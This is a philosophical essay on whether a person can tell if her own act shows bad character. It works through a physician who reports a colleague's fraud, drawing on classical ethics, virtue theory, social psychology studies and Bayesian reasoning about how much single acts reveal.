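# Judging one's own motives: can an agent tell whether its act shows bad character?

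## What is being asked when someone asks whether an act shows bad character?

To judge one's own motives is to say why one did something. People usually want to know this because they want to know what sort of person would do such a thing, such as whether she is selfish or dishonest. Moral philosophers have long argued about how an act's motive bears on its rightness and on the character of the person who did it, and psychologists have studied how well people can report why they acted. Both problems are harder when someone judges herself, because she may benefit from one of the answers and may not know all her motives.

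Suppose a physician, Dr Bauer, has worked for several years on the same hospital team as Dr Schmitt. She learns that Schmitt has billed a health insurer for more services than his patients received, including treatments at which he was not present. She reports this to the hospital's compliance department, which checks whether the hospital keeps to the law. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used this scenario, taken from earlier research on whistleblowers, to compare how people and language models judge her. Suppose also that Bauer and Schmitt have quarrelled in the past, and that a friend who hears about the report asks her, "Wasn't that spiteful?"

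### Four questions in one

The word "spiteful" can describe an act, a motive or a person, so Bauer could answer truthfully about one of them without telling the friend about the others. The friend is asking at least four things: whether it was wrong to report Schmitt, what Bauer intended, what motivated her, and what kind of person she is.

The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, drew up a similar list for lawmakers. Anyone examining an act to decide on punishment should consider the act, its circumstances, the intention behind it, what the agent believed or failed to notice about the circumstances, the motive, and the general disposition that the act indicates. Wu and Dreher likewise asked about motive and character separately. Their respondents rated twelve statements about what Bauer wanted, such as to follow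 a moral obligation, help others, gain an advantage or harm others, and sixteen about her character, such as whether she is fair, loyal or forgiving.

Whether Bauer was wrong to report Schmitt depends on matters such as whether he billed for treatments he never gave, how much the fraud cost and who paid for it, and whether the compliance department was the proper place to go. It need not depend on her feelings. Her intention is what she set out to do or bring about. As Bentham points out in his chapter on intentionality, a person may intend the act itself or its consequences. Bauer intended to send the report, and she may also have intended to make Schmitt repay the money or lose his job.

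John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, held that the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention. The motive, by which he meant the feeling that makes the agent will the act, matters instead to how we judge the agent, especially if it indicates a lasting trait of character. He was replying to the clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies, who had imagined a tyrant who saves a drowning enemy only in order to torture him afterwards. Davies thought the tyrant's motive bears on whether the rescue was right. Mill replied that the tyrant's act differs from an ordinary rescue, as well as his motive, because pulling the man out of the water is only the first step of an act far worse than letting him drown.

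Mill's rule exempts the motive only "when it makes no difference in the act". If Bauer's dislike of Schmitt led her to inflate the sums, or to go to a national newspaper when telling the compliance department would have been enough, then her spite changed what she did, and it is fair to criticise the report itself. But if a colleague with no grudge would have sent the same words to the same office, then on Mill's view the report is as good coming from Bauer as from the colleague.

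English criminal law draws much the same line, sometimes with uncomfortable results. *The Unity of Motive* (Güver 2024) discusses the case of Inglis, a mother who injected her comatose son with a lethal dose of heroin because she believed he was suffering. The court convicted her of murder because she had intended to kill him, and her compassion had no bearing on the conviction. Critics object that such a doctrine goes against ordinary moral judgement. Whoever is right, the conviction does not establish whether she was cruel, and it would be strange to describe her character without mentioning why she killed him.

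A motive, then, is what moved the agent to act, as distinct from what she intended to bring about, and one act can have several motives. Theorists disagree about how distinct motives and intentions are. Some legal theorists treat a motive as a cause of the intention, typically an emotion or a trait. Others treat it as a further intention, the purpose for which the agent acted. Each view fits some ways of speaking, since "she reported him out of spite" sounds like it gives a cause and "she reported him to get his job" sounds like it gives a purpose. Güver argues that both kinds of sentence are about desires. To kill out of compassion is to kill from a desire to end someone's suffering. By the same reasoning, to report someone out of spite is to report him from a desire that he suffer.

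Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, denied that a motive is a cause and noted that some motives concern the past. A man who kills his brother's killer out of revenge has a motive, but revenge of this sort is not an intention for the future. If Bauer's true answer is "because he humiliated me in front of the team", she has given her motive without mentioning anything she meant to bring about. In other cases, a single desire, such as a wish to see Schmitt disgraced, can be both what moved her and part of what she intended.

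Not every feeling that accompanies an act is a motive for it. If Bauer's hands shook with anger while she typed, the anger explains the shaking, but it may not be why she sent the report. Güver makes the same point about a person who sobs over a death, whose sobbing expresses her grief but is not normally motivated by it.

A character trait is a lasting disposition to act, feel and choose in certain ways across situations. A vice is a morally bad character trait, such as cruelty, greed or vindictiveness. Traits differ from motives mainly in lasting longer and showing in more situations. Bauer can have a spiteful motive on a single day, but vindictiveness would have to last longer than that.

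Bentham's chapter *Human Dispositions in General* contains a case very close to hers. You catch a baker selling short weight and prosecute him only because you have a quarrel with him, not for gain, public spirit, reputation or religion. The act does good and the motive is ill will, and Bentham concludes that nothing follows about whether your disposition is good or bad. Public spirit could have prompted the same prosecution, and since no kinder motive held you back, nobody can tell whether your ill will would have prevailed against one. Perhaps he goes too far in saying that nothing follows, given that a quarrel was enough to send you to court. Still, the case shows that a useful act can have an ill-natured motive, and that someone who knows both facts may still not know what the person is like.

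The answers can differ in other ways. Bauer may have acted purely from duty this time and still be a vindictive woman with grudges against half the ward. Or she may have acted from duty but made a mistake in reporting Schmitt, because she had not checked the records and Schmitt's bills were in order. Bentham's term for her state of mind in the second case was "false consciousness", by which he meant only that the agent believes in circumstances that do not exist.

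### Which motives count

Suppose Bauer admits that she wanted Schmitt to lose his job. The friend still does not know whether that was spiteful, because she does not know why Bauer wanted it. A desire is ultimate when the agent wants something for its own sake, and instrumental when she wants it as a means to something else. If Bauer wanted Schmitt dismissed because he would otherwise have kept cheating the insurer, she wanted his dismissal as a means to ending the fraud. If she hoped to get his post, she wanted it as a means to her own advancement, which may be unattractive but is not spite. Her desire was spiteful only if she wanted him to suffer for its own sake. The questionnaire that Wu and Dreher used included the statement "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others", which does not distinguish harm as an end from harm as a means. Two respondents could therefore agree with it even if one thought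 Bauer wanted the harm for its own sake and the other thought she wanted it for some further purpose.

Many philosophers identify an agent's motives with her ultimate desires. Güver instead identifies them with her focal desires, those whose satisfaction completes the course of action she has begun. The dispute matters for the theory of action but less for judging Bauer, because on either account the friend has to learn what Bauer wanted the dismissal to achieve before she can tell whether the motive was spite or duty.

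Bauer may also have had more than one ultimate motive. She thought that she ought to report fraud, and she was glad to see Schmitt in trouble. Here one has to distinguish a motive that was present from a motive that was needed. A motive is present if the agent has it and it inclines her towards the act. It is needed if she would not have acted without it. With two motives there are four possibilities:

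| Would she have reported him without the spite? | Would she have reported him without the sense of duty? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Duty was needed; spite was present but not needed |
| No | Yes | Spite was needed; duty was present but not needed |
| No | No | Both were needed |
| Yes | Yes | Either was enough, so neither was needed |

The ill will of Bentham's prosecutor was a needed motive, since Bentham stipulates that the prosecutor would not have gone to court without it. Whether Bauer's motive was needed is an open question. An obvious test is to ask whether she would have reported a friend who had billed in the same way. Eslami (2024), in *Knowing One's Own Motivating Reasons*, suggests imagining relevantly different situations like this and considering whether one would act the same way in them. In his example, a person rebukes a friend for a racist comment and believes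 that the comment was her reason, but others can see that her reason was who made it. Imagining the same comment from someone else might correct her mistake, though Eslami warns that reflection will not always do so.

The question about the friend is a flawed test for spite because replacing Schmitt with a friend removes the spite but also adds loyalty, which is a motive for keeping quiet. Bauer might honestly say that she would not have reported a friend, even though spite made no difference in Schmitt's case. A colleague she neither likes nor dislikes is a better comparison. To test for duty, she has to change what Schmitt did and ask whether she would have reported him for a harmless lapse, such as handing in a form late, just because it would get him into trouble.

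Suppose she concludes, correctly, that spite was present but not needed for her to send the report. She can then tell her friend that she would have sent it anyway. That answers someone who suspects she wouldn't have sent it without the grudge, but not someone who wants to know whether any spite was involved.

### When her answer is worth having

Bauer has reasons to prefer one verdict. If she comes out of the conversation looking like a dutiful colleague, she keeps her friend's respect and her own, and she has a defence ready if Schmitt complains of a vendetta. Here, an agent is self-interested if she gains something from a favourable verdict on herself, whether or not she notices. The gain must come from the verdict, not the act, so Bauer may have damaged her career by reporting Schmitt and still be self-interested when her friend asks why she did it. An agent is well-meaning if she sincerely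 wants the true verdict and wants to act well. Bauer could be both, because she may badly want the truth even though her standing with her friend depends on the verdict.

An agent judging her own motives can go wrong in two ways. She can clear herself of a bad motive or vice that she has, which is a false acquittal, or find in herself one that she does not have, which is a false conviction. Philosophers of mind draw a parallel distinction for mental states in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) calls a person infallible about her mental states if she can never be mistaken that she is in one, and omniscient about them if being in one guarantees that she knows it. Its example is Kate, who trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she does not. Kate is not infallible, because she ascribes to herself a distrust that she lacks, and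 she is not omniscient, because she misses the trust that she has. In the same way, a false conviction of spite is a failure of infallibility, and a false acquittal is a failure of omniscience. Few if any philosophers today think that people are infallible or omniscient about all their mental states.

Reliability is a more modest standard. An agent is reliable about her motives or character if she seldom acquits herself when the bad motive or vice is present and seldom convicts herself when it is absent. Counting these errors requires first settling what the verdict is about. If Bauer had a spiteful motive but would have made the report without it, "I did it from duty, not from spite" is a false acquittal when the question is whether she had any spiteful motive, but a correct answer when the question is whether the report depended on one.

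Both error rates have to be low, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hundred physicians have each reported a colleague, twenty of them out of spite. If all hundred acquit themselves of spite, eighty are right, but a friend who hears one of these acquittals learns nothing from it. The chance that the speaker acted out of spite is still twenty in a hundred, because she would have said the same thing either way. If all hundred convict themselves, there are no false acquittals, but the friend again learns nothing. Someone who knows that people flatter themselves therefore cannot correct for it by confessing to every bad motive she can think of.

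Now suppose the physicians make each error one time in ten. Of the twenty who acted out of spite, eighteen convict themselves and two acquit themselves. Of the other eighty, eight convict themselves and seventy-two acquit themselves. An acquittal is now informative, since only two of the seventy-four who acquit themselves, under 3 per cent, acted out of spite. But of the twenty-six who convict themselves, eight, or about 31 per cent, are wrong. The physicians are fairly good judges, but they make this many false self-convictions because most of the group did not act out of spite.

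More generally, an agent's verdict on herself is worthless as evidence if she is just as likely to acquit herself with the bad motive as without it. This happens exactly when her rates of false acquittal and false conviction add up to one, as they do for the physician who always acquits herself (one plus zero), the one who always convicts herself (zero plus one), and the one who tosses a fair coin (half plus half).

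## How much can one act show about a person's character?

Suppose Dr Bauer correctly concludes that she reported Dr Schmitt partly out of spite. That alone does not make her vindictive. How much the act counts against her character depends partly on what a vice is, and partly on how often people who are not vindictive would do the same thing.

### Acts and settled states

In Book II, chapter 4 of *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares virtue to knowledge of grammar. Someone can write a correct sentence by luck or from dictation without knowing grammar. He gives three conditions for doing a just act in the way a just person does it. The agent must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable state of character. Bauer meets the first two conditions if she knows that Schmitt's bills are false and reports them because she thinks it right. Whether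 she meets the third depends on what she would do if the culprit were a friend or the head of the hospital, and nobody can tell that from her report.

Aristotle makes a matching claim about bad acts in Book V. In chapter 6 he writes that a man can steal without being a thief if he acted from passion and not from choice. Chapter 8 sorts the harms people do to each other by the agent's state of mind. If nobody could have expected the harm, it is a misfortune. If the agent could have expected it but meant no ill, it is a mistake. If he knew what he was doing but had not deliberated, as when people strike out in anger, he has done an injustice, but that does not make him an unjust man. He is unjust and wicked if he harmed someone by choice, which for Aristotle means from a desire he reached by deliberating.

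Suppose Schmitt humiliated Bauer in front of the team, and an hour later Bauer wrote and sent a report that exaggerated the sums. On Aristotle's account, she did Schmitt an injustice, but the act does not show that she is unjust. It would show this if she had thought about it for a month and then decided to exaggerate the sums. So Aristotle allows that one act can reveal a vice if the agent chose it, and he says in Book III that choice is a better guide to character than acts are. But an observer sees only the act and has to guess at the choice. The agent may be no better able to tell, if Aristotle is right that people do not notice their own vices.

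Acts also produce character. According to the *Nicomachean Ethics*, people become just or unjust by how they deal with others, and in general "states of character arise out of like activities". A spiteful report could therefore start a vice in someone who did not yet have one. If Bauer enjoys Schmitt's disgrace and starts to look for another colleague to report, her friend might say ten years later that this was when she became vindictive. It would still have been false to call her vindictive on the day she made the report.

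David Hume held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that acts matter morally only as signs of something lasting in the agent. He reasoned that we praise and blame people, who outlast their acts, so praise and blame must concern something in the person that also lasts. If an act comes from no lasting principle in the agent's mind, it has no bearing on whether we should love or hate her, and morality does not consider it. Hume used this to explain why we blame people less for what they do in haste than for what they plan, because a hasty temper operates only now and then and does not affect the whole character. He also used it to explain why repentance can clear a person who has truly reformed, since her old crimes are no longer evidence of what she is like.

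In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793, 6:20), Immanuel Kant says that we call a person evil because her acts allow us to infer evil maxims in her, not simply because they break the moral law. A maxim is the rule on which someone acts, such as "I will harm people who humiliate me whenever it is safe to do so". Experience can show that an act breaks the law, and an agent can notice that she broke it knowingly. But nobody can observe another person's maxims, and an agent cannot easily observe even her own. Kant concludes that experience cannot securely support the judgement that someone is evil. To call her evil, we would have to infer an underlying evil maxim a priori (without relying on experience) from several consciously evil acts "or even from a single one". From that maxim we would then have to infer a more general one that is the ground of all her evil maxims.

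On this account the number of acts hardly matters, because the a priori inference works from a single act or not at all. But Kant was asking about something more basic than vindictiveness. A person is evil in his sense if her deepest maxim puts self-love above the moral law, and he did not think anyone could be partly good and partly evil in this respect. The friend wants to know only whether Bauer tends to pursue grudges, and she would accept good evidence instead of proof.

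### Can a single act be vicious in itself?

In *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, Thomas Hurka (2006) asks whether words like "generous" and "malicious" apply first to people or to particular acts, desires and feelings. On the dispositional view, which he attributes to Aristotle and most modern virtue ethicists, they apply first to lasting traits, and an act is generous only if it comes from the trait of generosity. On the occurrent-state view, which he defends and finds in the work of W. D. Ross, they apply first to what goes on in someone's mind at a given time, so wanting another person's pain for its own sake is malicious even if one rarely wants it. A malicious person is then someone disposed to have such desires and act on them.

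The two views differ about acts done out of character. Suppose a gentle man who has kept dogs for thirty years and never hurt one kicks a stray because he wants to hear it yelp. The occurrent-state view implies that the kick was vicious although the man is not. The dispositional view implies that the kick was only the sort of thing a vicious man would do.

Hurka appeals to what people ordinarily say. Anyone who sees a stranger kick a dog for the pleasure of hurting it will call the act vicious, without adding the condition that he would do it again in similar circumstances. It also makes sense to tell someone that a gift was uncharacteristically generous of her. And if a soldier threw himself on a grenade to save his comrades, it would be obnoxious for a committee to refuse him a medal on the grounds that he might have been acting out of character.

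A defender of the dispositional view can fairly reply that the dog owner's kick was wrong, that it hurt the dog and that it came from an ugly desire, but that it was not "vicious". She would then agree with Hurka about nearly everything except how to use that word. Hurka thinks that a dispute about value usually lies behind the dispute about words, so he asks us to compare two acts done from the same desire, equally strong in each case, where one act is in character and the other is not. He sees no reason to think that a kind act is worth less if the person seldom does such things, and by the same reasoning the dog owner's kick is no better for being his first.

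The comparison might seem unrealistic, because someone who acts out of character may be acting on a whim that the slightest opposing impulse would have overcome, while a settled trait supplies deeper and stronger desires. Hurka has two answers. First, a settled motive can be weak if the motives that oppose it are always weaker, and an uncharacteristic motive can be strong, as when a timid soldier for once cares so much about his comrades that he dies for them. Second, the strength of a desire is a fact about the time of the act, and the lasting trait is at most evidence of that strength.

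This second answer matters for Bauer because it separates what makes a report spiteful from how anyone can tell that it is. Hurka stipulates that the dog-kicker's desire is "evident", but real motives seldom are. If Bauer's motive is in doubt, her past conduct is relevant after all, as evidence of what she wanted that day. Hurka says that people ordinarily ignore conduct at other times when they judge whether an act was virtuous, but experiments only partly support him. The studies in *Moral contamination* found that people give less credit for good deeds to someone with an immoral past. Even a minor fault, such as habitually making a rude gesture behind people's backs, reduced the credit for all but the most heroic acts. The results for bad deeds fit Hurka better, since a good past did not reduce the blame. Participants blamed a generally good person who had deliberately broken a child's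 arm as much as they would have blamed anyone else. Yet they thought her less likely to do it again than someone they knew nothing about, so they evidently still gave some weight to what else they knew about her.

Hurka points out that words like "just" have a use that has nothing to do with motives. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only to keep his customers has still done what is just. In Aristotle's example of a man who steals but is not a thief, the theft can be unjust in this sense although the man is not, so the example need not count against the dispositional view. "Spiteful" has no such use, because calling an act spiteful always describes why someone did it.

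### Do people have such traits at all?

Anyone who infers a vice from an act assumes that people have vices. Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), doubted this because experiments had found that small changes in a situation greatly changed what people did. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent theology students to another building to give a talk, and placed a man slumped and coughing in a doorway on their route. They found that 63 per cent of the students with time to spare offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a great hurry. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that honesty on one kind of test was only weakly correlated with honesty on another (about 0.23 on average).

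Harman thought there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. Doris was more moderate and allowed for local traits, which are stable but hold only in a narrow range of situations. On his account, Bauer might reliably retaliate against colleagues who humiliate her in public but be forgiving with everyone else. Her friend could then learn little more from her report than what to expect the next time a colleague humiliates her. The friend would probably infer more than that. People tend to attribute behaviour to the agent's disposition even when the situation explains it. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, and Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) cite a description of it as perhaps the most repeatable result in social psychology.

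Defenders of virtue either question the experiments or deny that they bear on the philosophical claims (Hurka, 2020, *Virtues and vices*). Philosophers most often reply that a virtue, as Aristotle understood it, is more than a habit of behaving in one way. It includes seeing what a situation calls for and acting for the right reasons. Few people ever manage this, so it is no surprise when most people fail in an experiment. How the agent sees her situation also matters. A child who keeps a coin he has found may not think this is dishonest, even if the experimenter does, and his behaviour may be consistent by his own standards. Most of these experiments also observed each person only once, so they cannot show that anyone behaved inconsistently.

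This reply protects the idea of virtue by making virtue rare. If vices are equally demanding, they will be rare too, and the reply does not explain what people who have neither are like. Hurka's view avoids the difficulty by treating help given out of real concern as generous, whatever caused the concern, even if the same person does not help in a slightly different situation. But this only defends calling acts generous or spiteful, and Bauer is asking about her own character.

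Christian Miller argues in *Moral Character* (2013) that most people have mixed traits rather than virtues or vices. These are lasting dispositions that hold across many situations but contain both good and bad tendencies. For example, most people are inclined to cheat when they would gain by it and expect to get away with it, but they also believe that cheating is wrong and want to think of themselves as honest, so they often cheat less than they could. One stable set of beliefs and desires may explain why the same woman returns extra change to a cashier and pads her expenses at work. Miller gives a similar account of aggression. If he is right, a person who is neither cruel nor vindictive will still occasionally do something spiteful when someone humiliates her, which makes a spiteful act weaker evidence of a vindictive character.

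### How to weigh an act

Bayes' rule shows by how much. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To apply the rule, take the odds that the person has the vice before considering the act, and multiply them by the act's likelihood ratio:

odds after the act = odds before the act × (probability of the act if she has the vice ÷ probability of the act if she lacks it)

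Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 physicians have each quarrelled with a colleague and then found out that he is committing fraud, and that 100 of them are vindictive. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the vindictive physicians, and 20 per cent of the others, would report the colleague the same day without speaking to him first. Then 40 vindictive physicians and 180 others would do this. If Bauer did it, the probability that she is vindictive rises from 10 per cent to 40 out of 220, or about 18 per cent. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds that she is vindictive rise from 1:9 to 2:9.

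Suppose that Bauer also sent the file to every hospital within a hundred miles so that Schmitt would never work again. If 30 per cent of vindictive physicians would do something like this and only 1 per cent of others would, the likelihood ratio is 30. Taken by itself, this act raises the odds that Bauer is vindictive to 30 to 9, or about 77 per cent. The act is strong evidence even though most vindictive physicians would not do it, because almost no other physicians would.

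The result also depends on how common the vice is. If only one physician in a hundred is vindictive, which is closer to what Miller would expect, an act thirty times more likely from a vindictive physician than from any other raises the probability of vindictiveness from 1 per cent to about 23 per cent. Someone who knows only the ratio may therefore be wrong more often than not in concluding that the physician is vindictive.

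A very bad act can be weak evidence of bad character if most people would do the same in that situation. Stanley Milgram (1963) found that 26 of 40 men obeyed an experimenter who told them to give another man what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Suppose four of the 40 were cruel. Even if all four obeyed, they would make up only about 15 per cent of the 26 who did, so learning that a man obeyed would raise the chance that he was cruel from 10 per cent to at most about 15 per cent.

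Several weak pieces of evidence can add up. Suppose Bauer has done three things, each with a likelihood ratio of 2: she reported Schmitt without speaking to him, had a neighbour's car towed after an argument about noise, and voted against a cousin's membership of a club because of an old slight. If the three acts are independent, the ratios multiply to 8, and the odds that she is vindictive rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47 per cent. Independence here means that, among vindictive people and among others taken separately, someone who has done one of these things is no more likely to have done the next.

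Three acts in the same situation are not independent in this way. Suppose Bauer reports Schmitt three times in a month, and he keeps insulting her throughout. Whatever provoked her first report could also provoke the next two, whether or not she is vindictive. Suppose 90 per cent of vindictive physicians would report him again after the first report, as would 80 per cent of non-vindictive physicians. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. If the same holds for the third, the three ratios multiply to about 2.5, and the probability that she is vindictive rises to 22 per cent.

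| Evidence (all figures invented) | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that she is vindictive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| One act with a ratio of 2 | 2 | 18% |
| Three such acts against the same man | 2.5 | 22% |
| Three such acts in unrelated situations | 8 | 47% |
| One act with a ratio of 30 | 30 | 77% |

Repeated reports about Schmitt make it less likely that the first was an accident or the result of a passing mood. They are good evidence of what Doris would call a local trait, a readiness to retaliate against Schmitt, but weak evidence about how she treats everyone else. People seem to reason in a similar way about others. In *The attribution cube and moral evaluations*, Forsyth and Pope described people who kept or broke norms such as telling the truth or keeping a promise. Participants attributed an act to moral character mainly when the person acted that way repeatedly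 and in other situations as well. They did so less when the act was specific to one situation and the person did not repeat it.

Bauer should also count the occasions on which she did nothing. Suppose 40 per cent of vindictive people retaliate when insulted, and 20 per cent of others do. Then 60 per cent of vindictive people and 80 per cent of others let an insult pass, so each insult she ignores has a likelihood ratio of 0.75. After one act of retaliation and two ignored insults, the probability that she is vindictive is about 11 per cent, almost unchanged. Most people can find a few spiteful acts in their past, and anyone who counts only those will overestimate what they show.

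So far the only question has been whether she has the vice, but several motives could explain the same choice. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how people infer a person's motives from her choices, using games in which one player chooses between two ways of paying herself and a passive partner. In their model, how much the player likes an option depends on separate weights for her own payoff, her partner's payoff, her dislike of getting less than the partner and her dislike of getting more. An observer starts by spreading his credence over a range of possible weights. After each choice, he shifts credence towards the weights that made that choice more likely.

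In a made-up example, a player gets 3 and chooses whether her partner gets 3 or 5. She gives him 3. She may wish him ill, or she may wish him well enough but hate getting less than he does. Watching her make the same choice ten times will not settle which. A choice between 3 for each of them and 3 for her with 1 for him would reveal more. If she only hates being behind, she has no reason to take away his two units, because she is not behind in either case. If she takes them away, ill will becomes much more likely, though she may simply enjoy being ahead. In the actual games, with payoffs from 1 to 5 drawn at random, Stanley and colleagues compared their model with more than 15,000 models in which observers assign others to a few fixed types. Their model better predicted people's guesses about each other. Observers apparently think of a person as more or less selfish or spiteful, rather than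 as one type or another. A friend who reasons like this would ask how vindictive Bauer is, and would expect a little vindictiveness even in people who do not have a vindictive character.

### How observers judge character from acts

People treat good and bad acts differently when they judge someone from a single act. The psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed an explanation in 1979. Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues described it and tested it further in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (2017). Observers expect a very honest person to be honest almost always, but they expect a very dishonest person to act both honestly and dishonestly, because honesty is often useful. In an earlier experiment by Reeder and others, participants thought a very dishonest person would be more likely to try to act very honestly for a reward than a very honest person would be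 to try to act very dishonestly.

These expectations make bad acts stronger evidence than good ones. Suppose that a dishonest person lies on 30 per cent of the occasions when lying would benefit them, and an honest person on 1 per cent. A lie then has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of dishonesty. The honest person tells the truth on 99 per cent of these occasions and the dishonest person on 70 per cent, so a true statement has a ratio of only 1.4 in favour of honesty. An observer with these beliefs would be right to give more weight to one lie than to one true statement. Rusconi and colleagues cite an experiment by Trafimow and Schneider in which a single dishonest act led most participants to call the person dishonest.

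Reeder and Brewer's theory, as *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017) explains it, treats honesty and loyalty differently from kindness, friendliness and charity. When someone does one unkind thing, observers are not confident that she is an unkind person. She may have been in a bad mood, or the other person may have been unkind first. One false bill would persuade most observers that Schmitt is dishonest, but Bauer's one spiteful report, made after a quarrel, looks more like an unkind act than a dishonest one. If observers judge vindictiveness as they judge unkindness, they will need to see more of Bauer before they call her vindictive. They may think differently if she lied in the report.

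The paper's experiment gives the theory limited support. When 125 students rated people in 32 short scenarios, they took an average of 2.9 seconds for acts that count as revealing under the theory and 3.3 seconds for other acts. But the revealing acts included displays of intelligence and creativity as well as dishonesty and disloyalty, so the result does not isolate the effect of immoral acts. The reported p-value is below 0.001, but the test statistic corresponds to one of about 0.05.

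Reeder and Brewer's asymmetry may hold only for extreme cases. Rusconi and colleagues asked 48 Italian students how likely an honest person was to behave dishonestly and how likely a dishonest person was to behave honestly. They asked the same about 14 other moral traits, and left out the word "very" when describing each person. On average, participants thought the good person was about 6 percentage points more likely than the bad person to act out of character (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 10). The difference was in the same direction in a second study, which asked 52 students how many acts out of ten would be out of character and took into account how common they thought the traits were.

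If observers applied these expectations consistently, they would give bad acts less weight than good ones. For example, if a fair person acts unfairly 40 per cent of the time and an unfair person acts fairly 30 per cent of the time, an unfair act has a likelihood ratio of 70 to 40, or 1.75, in favour of unfairness, while a fair act has a ratio of 60 to 30, or 2, in favour of fairness. Rusconi and colleagues suggest that people expect lapses from good people because it is safer to misjudge a good person than to trust a bad one. If so, these expectations are partly precautions, and someone who applies them to herself will judge her own character more harshly than the evidence justifies.

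Observers are also quicker to see someone get worse than to see her improve. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* describes an experiment by Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien in which participants read about an office worker named Barbara who sometimes held doors for colleagues and sometimes spread gossip. They said how many weeks a change in her behaviour would have to last before they thought she had changed morally. A few bad acts were enough for them to think she had become worse, but it took many good ones for them to think she had improved. The amount of harm someone does also seems to affect judgements more than the amount of good. *The preference for potential in competence, not in morality* recounts a study by Klein and Epley in which participants thought a professor just as nice for giving away $10,000 of an $80,000 grant as for giving away all of it. But if he found a bag containing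 $80,000, they thought him less nice for keeping all the money than for keeping $10,000 and handing the rest to the police.

Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011) showed in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* that the less immoral of two acts can reveal more about a person's character. They asked 68 undergraduates to compare two men who had each found out that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One man, in a rage, beats up his girlfriend, and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat. Participants compared the acts and the men's characters on scales where 4 meant no difference, lower numbers meant the woman-beater was worse, and higher numbers meant the cat-beater was worse. On average, they judged beating the woman to be the more immoral act (3.04) but thought the cat-beater had the worse character (4.47). About three-quarters of the participants showed this pattern individually.

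People might judge differently when they see only one of the men, so Tannenbaum and colleagues repeated the study with 273 adults. Each participant read about one man and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100, with higher numbers being worse. Participants rated the act 73 when the victim was the cat and 80 when it was the woman. They rated the man's character 61 when he beat the cat and 51 when he beat the woman.

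Rarity does not seem to explain the pattern, although an act that few people do is often more revealing. Participants in the first study did think that beating a cat was the rarer act. But those who thought it especially rare judged the man's character no more harshly than the rest did, and the pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for rarity. Chakroff and Young (2015) found something similar in four studies of impure acts, which people find degrading or disgusting. Participants attributed these acts to the person more than they did harmful acts. The difference did not depend on how wrong or how common they thought the acts were, though how abnormal the acts seemed explained part of it. It persisted when the researchers specified what in the situation had led the person to act.

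In a final experiment, Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 81 adults to choose between two candidates for chief executive. One wanted $2 million a year. The other wanted $1 million and a signing bonus worth $40,000, which varied between participants: cash, a marble table, or a marble table engraved with his portrait. On a scale from −3 to 3, with positive numbers favouring the cheaper candidate, the average preference was 0.83 when he asked for cash, −0.54 when he asked for the plain table, and −1.04 when he asked for the engraved one. On average, then, participants preferred to pay almost a million dollars a year more rather than hire a man who wanted a table. They rated the request for either table as more revealing of what he was really like than his rival's salary demand, and this statistically accounted for about a fifth of the effect.

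These experiments measured how much participants believed an act revealed, not whether they were right. Testing that would require following people who had done such things to see what else they did. Tannenbaum and colleagues note that cruelty to animals predicts other antisocial behaviour fairly well. A plausible reason is that the situation explains less of the cruelty. The man who beats his girlfriend is angry with her, but the cat has done nothing to provoke the man who beats it. Small details of Bauer's conduct could be revealing for the same reason. Sending a copy of the report to Schmitt's elderly mother, for example, would add little to the damage, but it wasn't needed to stop the fraud, and few people without a grudge would think of it.

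## Does acting on a value show that one has the vice it opposes?

Suppose Dr Bauer sent one accurate report to the right office and did nothing as revealing as writing to Schmitt's mother. She tells her friend that she sent the report because fraud is unjust. The friend answers that people who keep talking about justice are usually vindictive, and so treats the value Bauer acted on as evidence against her.

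The inference is that someone who acts on a value, or insists on it, has the vice contrary to it or is at least tempted by that vice. One might infer from Bauer's acting on justice that she is vindictive, or from a colleague's insistence on honesty that he is tempted to lie. The two cases differ because dishonesty would lead the colleague to do the opposite of what he recommends, while a vindictive physician might send the same report as a just one. So someone who suspects the colleague thinks he is holding back an impulse to lie, while someone who suspects Bauer thinks she is acting on a vindictive impulse and calling it justice.

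Acting on a value cannot, in general, be evidence that one has the vice it opposes. If a colleague told the truth when lying would have benefited them, and this made it more likely that they were dishonest, then by the rules of probability, lying would have made it less likely. But moralists and psychologists have given reasons to think the inference holds for some values or some people.

### Do only tempted people need values?

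In *Virtues and Vices* (1978), the philosopher Philippa Foot argued that each virtue corrects a way people tend to go wrong, either because something tempts them or because they care too little. Courage is a virtue because fear tempts people to run away, and temperance is one because pleasure tempts them to excess. Justice and charity make up for weak motivation. Foot thought people would not need a virtue of justice if they cared about the rights of others as much as they care about their own.

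Foot's thesis is about human beings in general, so it doesn't imply that whoever acts on justice has something to correct. It explains why courage counts as a virtue at all, but leaves open whether any particular courageous person wants to run away. Similarly, countries have speed limits because drivers tend to go too fast, but a driver who keeps to the limit may have no wish to go faster. The thesis wouldn't point to vindictiveness in Bauer's case either. According to Foot, justice corrects a lack of concern for other people's rights, so at worst Bauer would turn out to care too little about the insurer.

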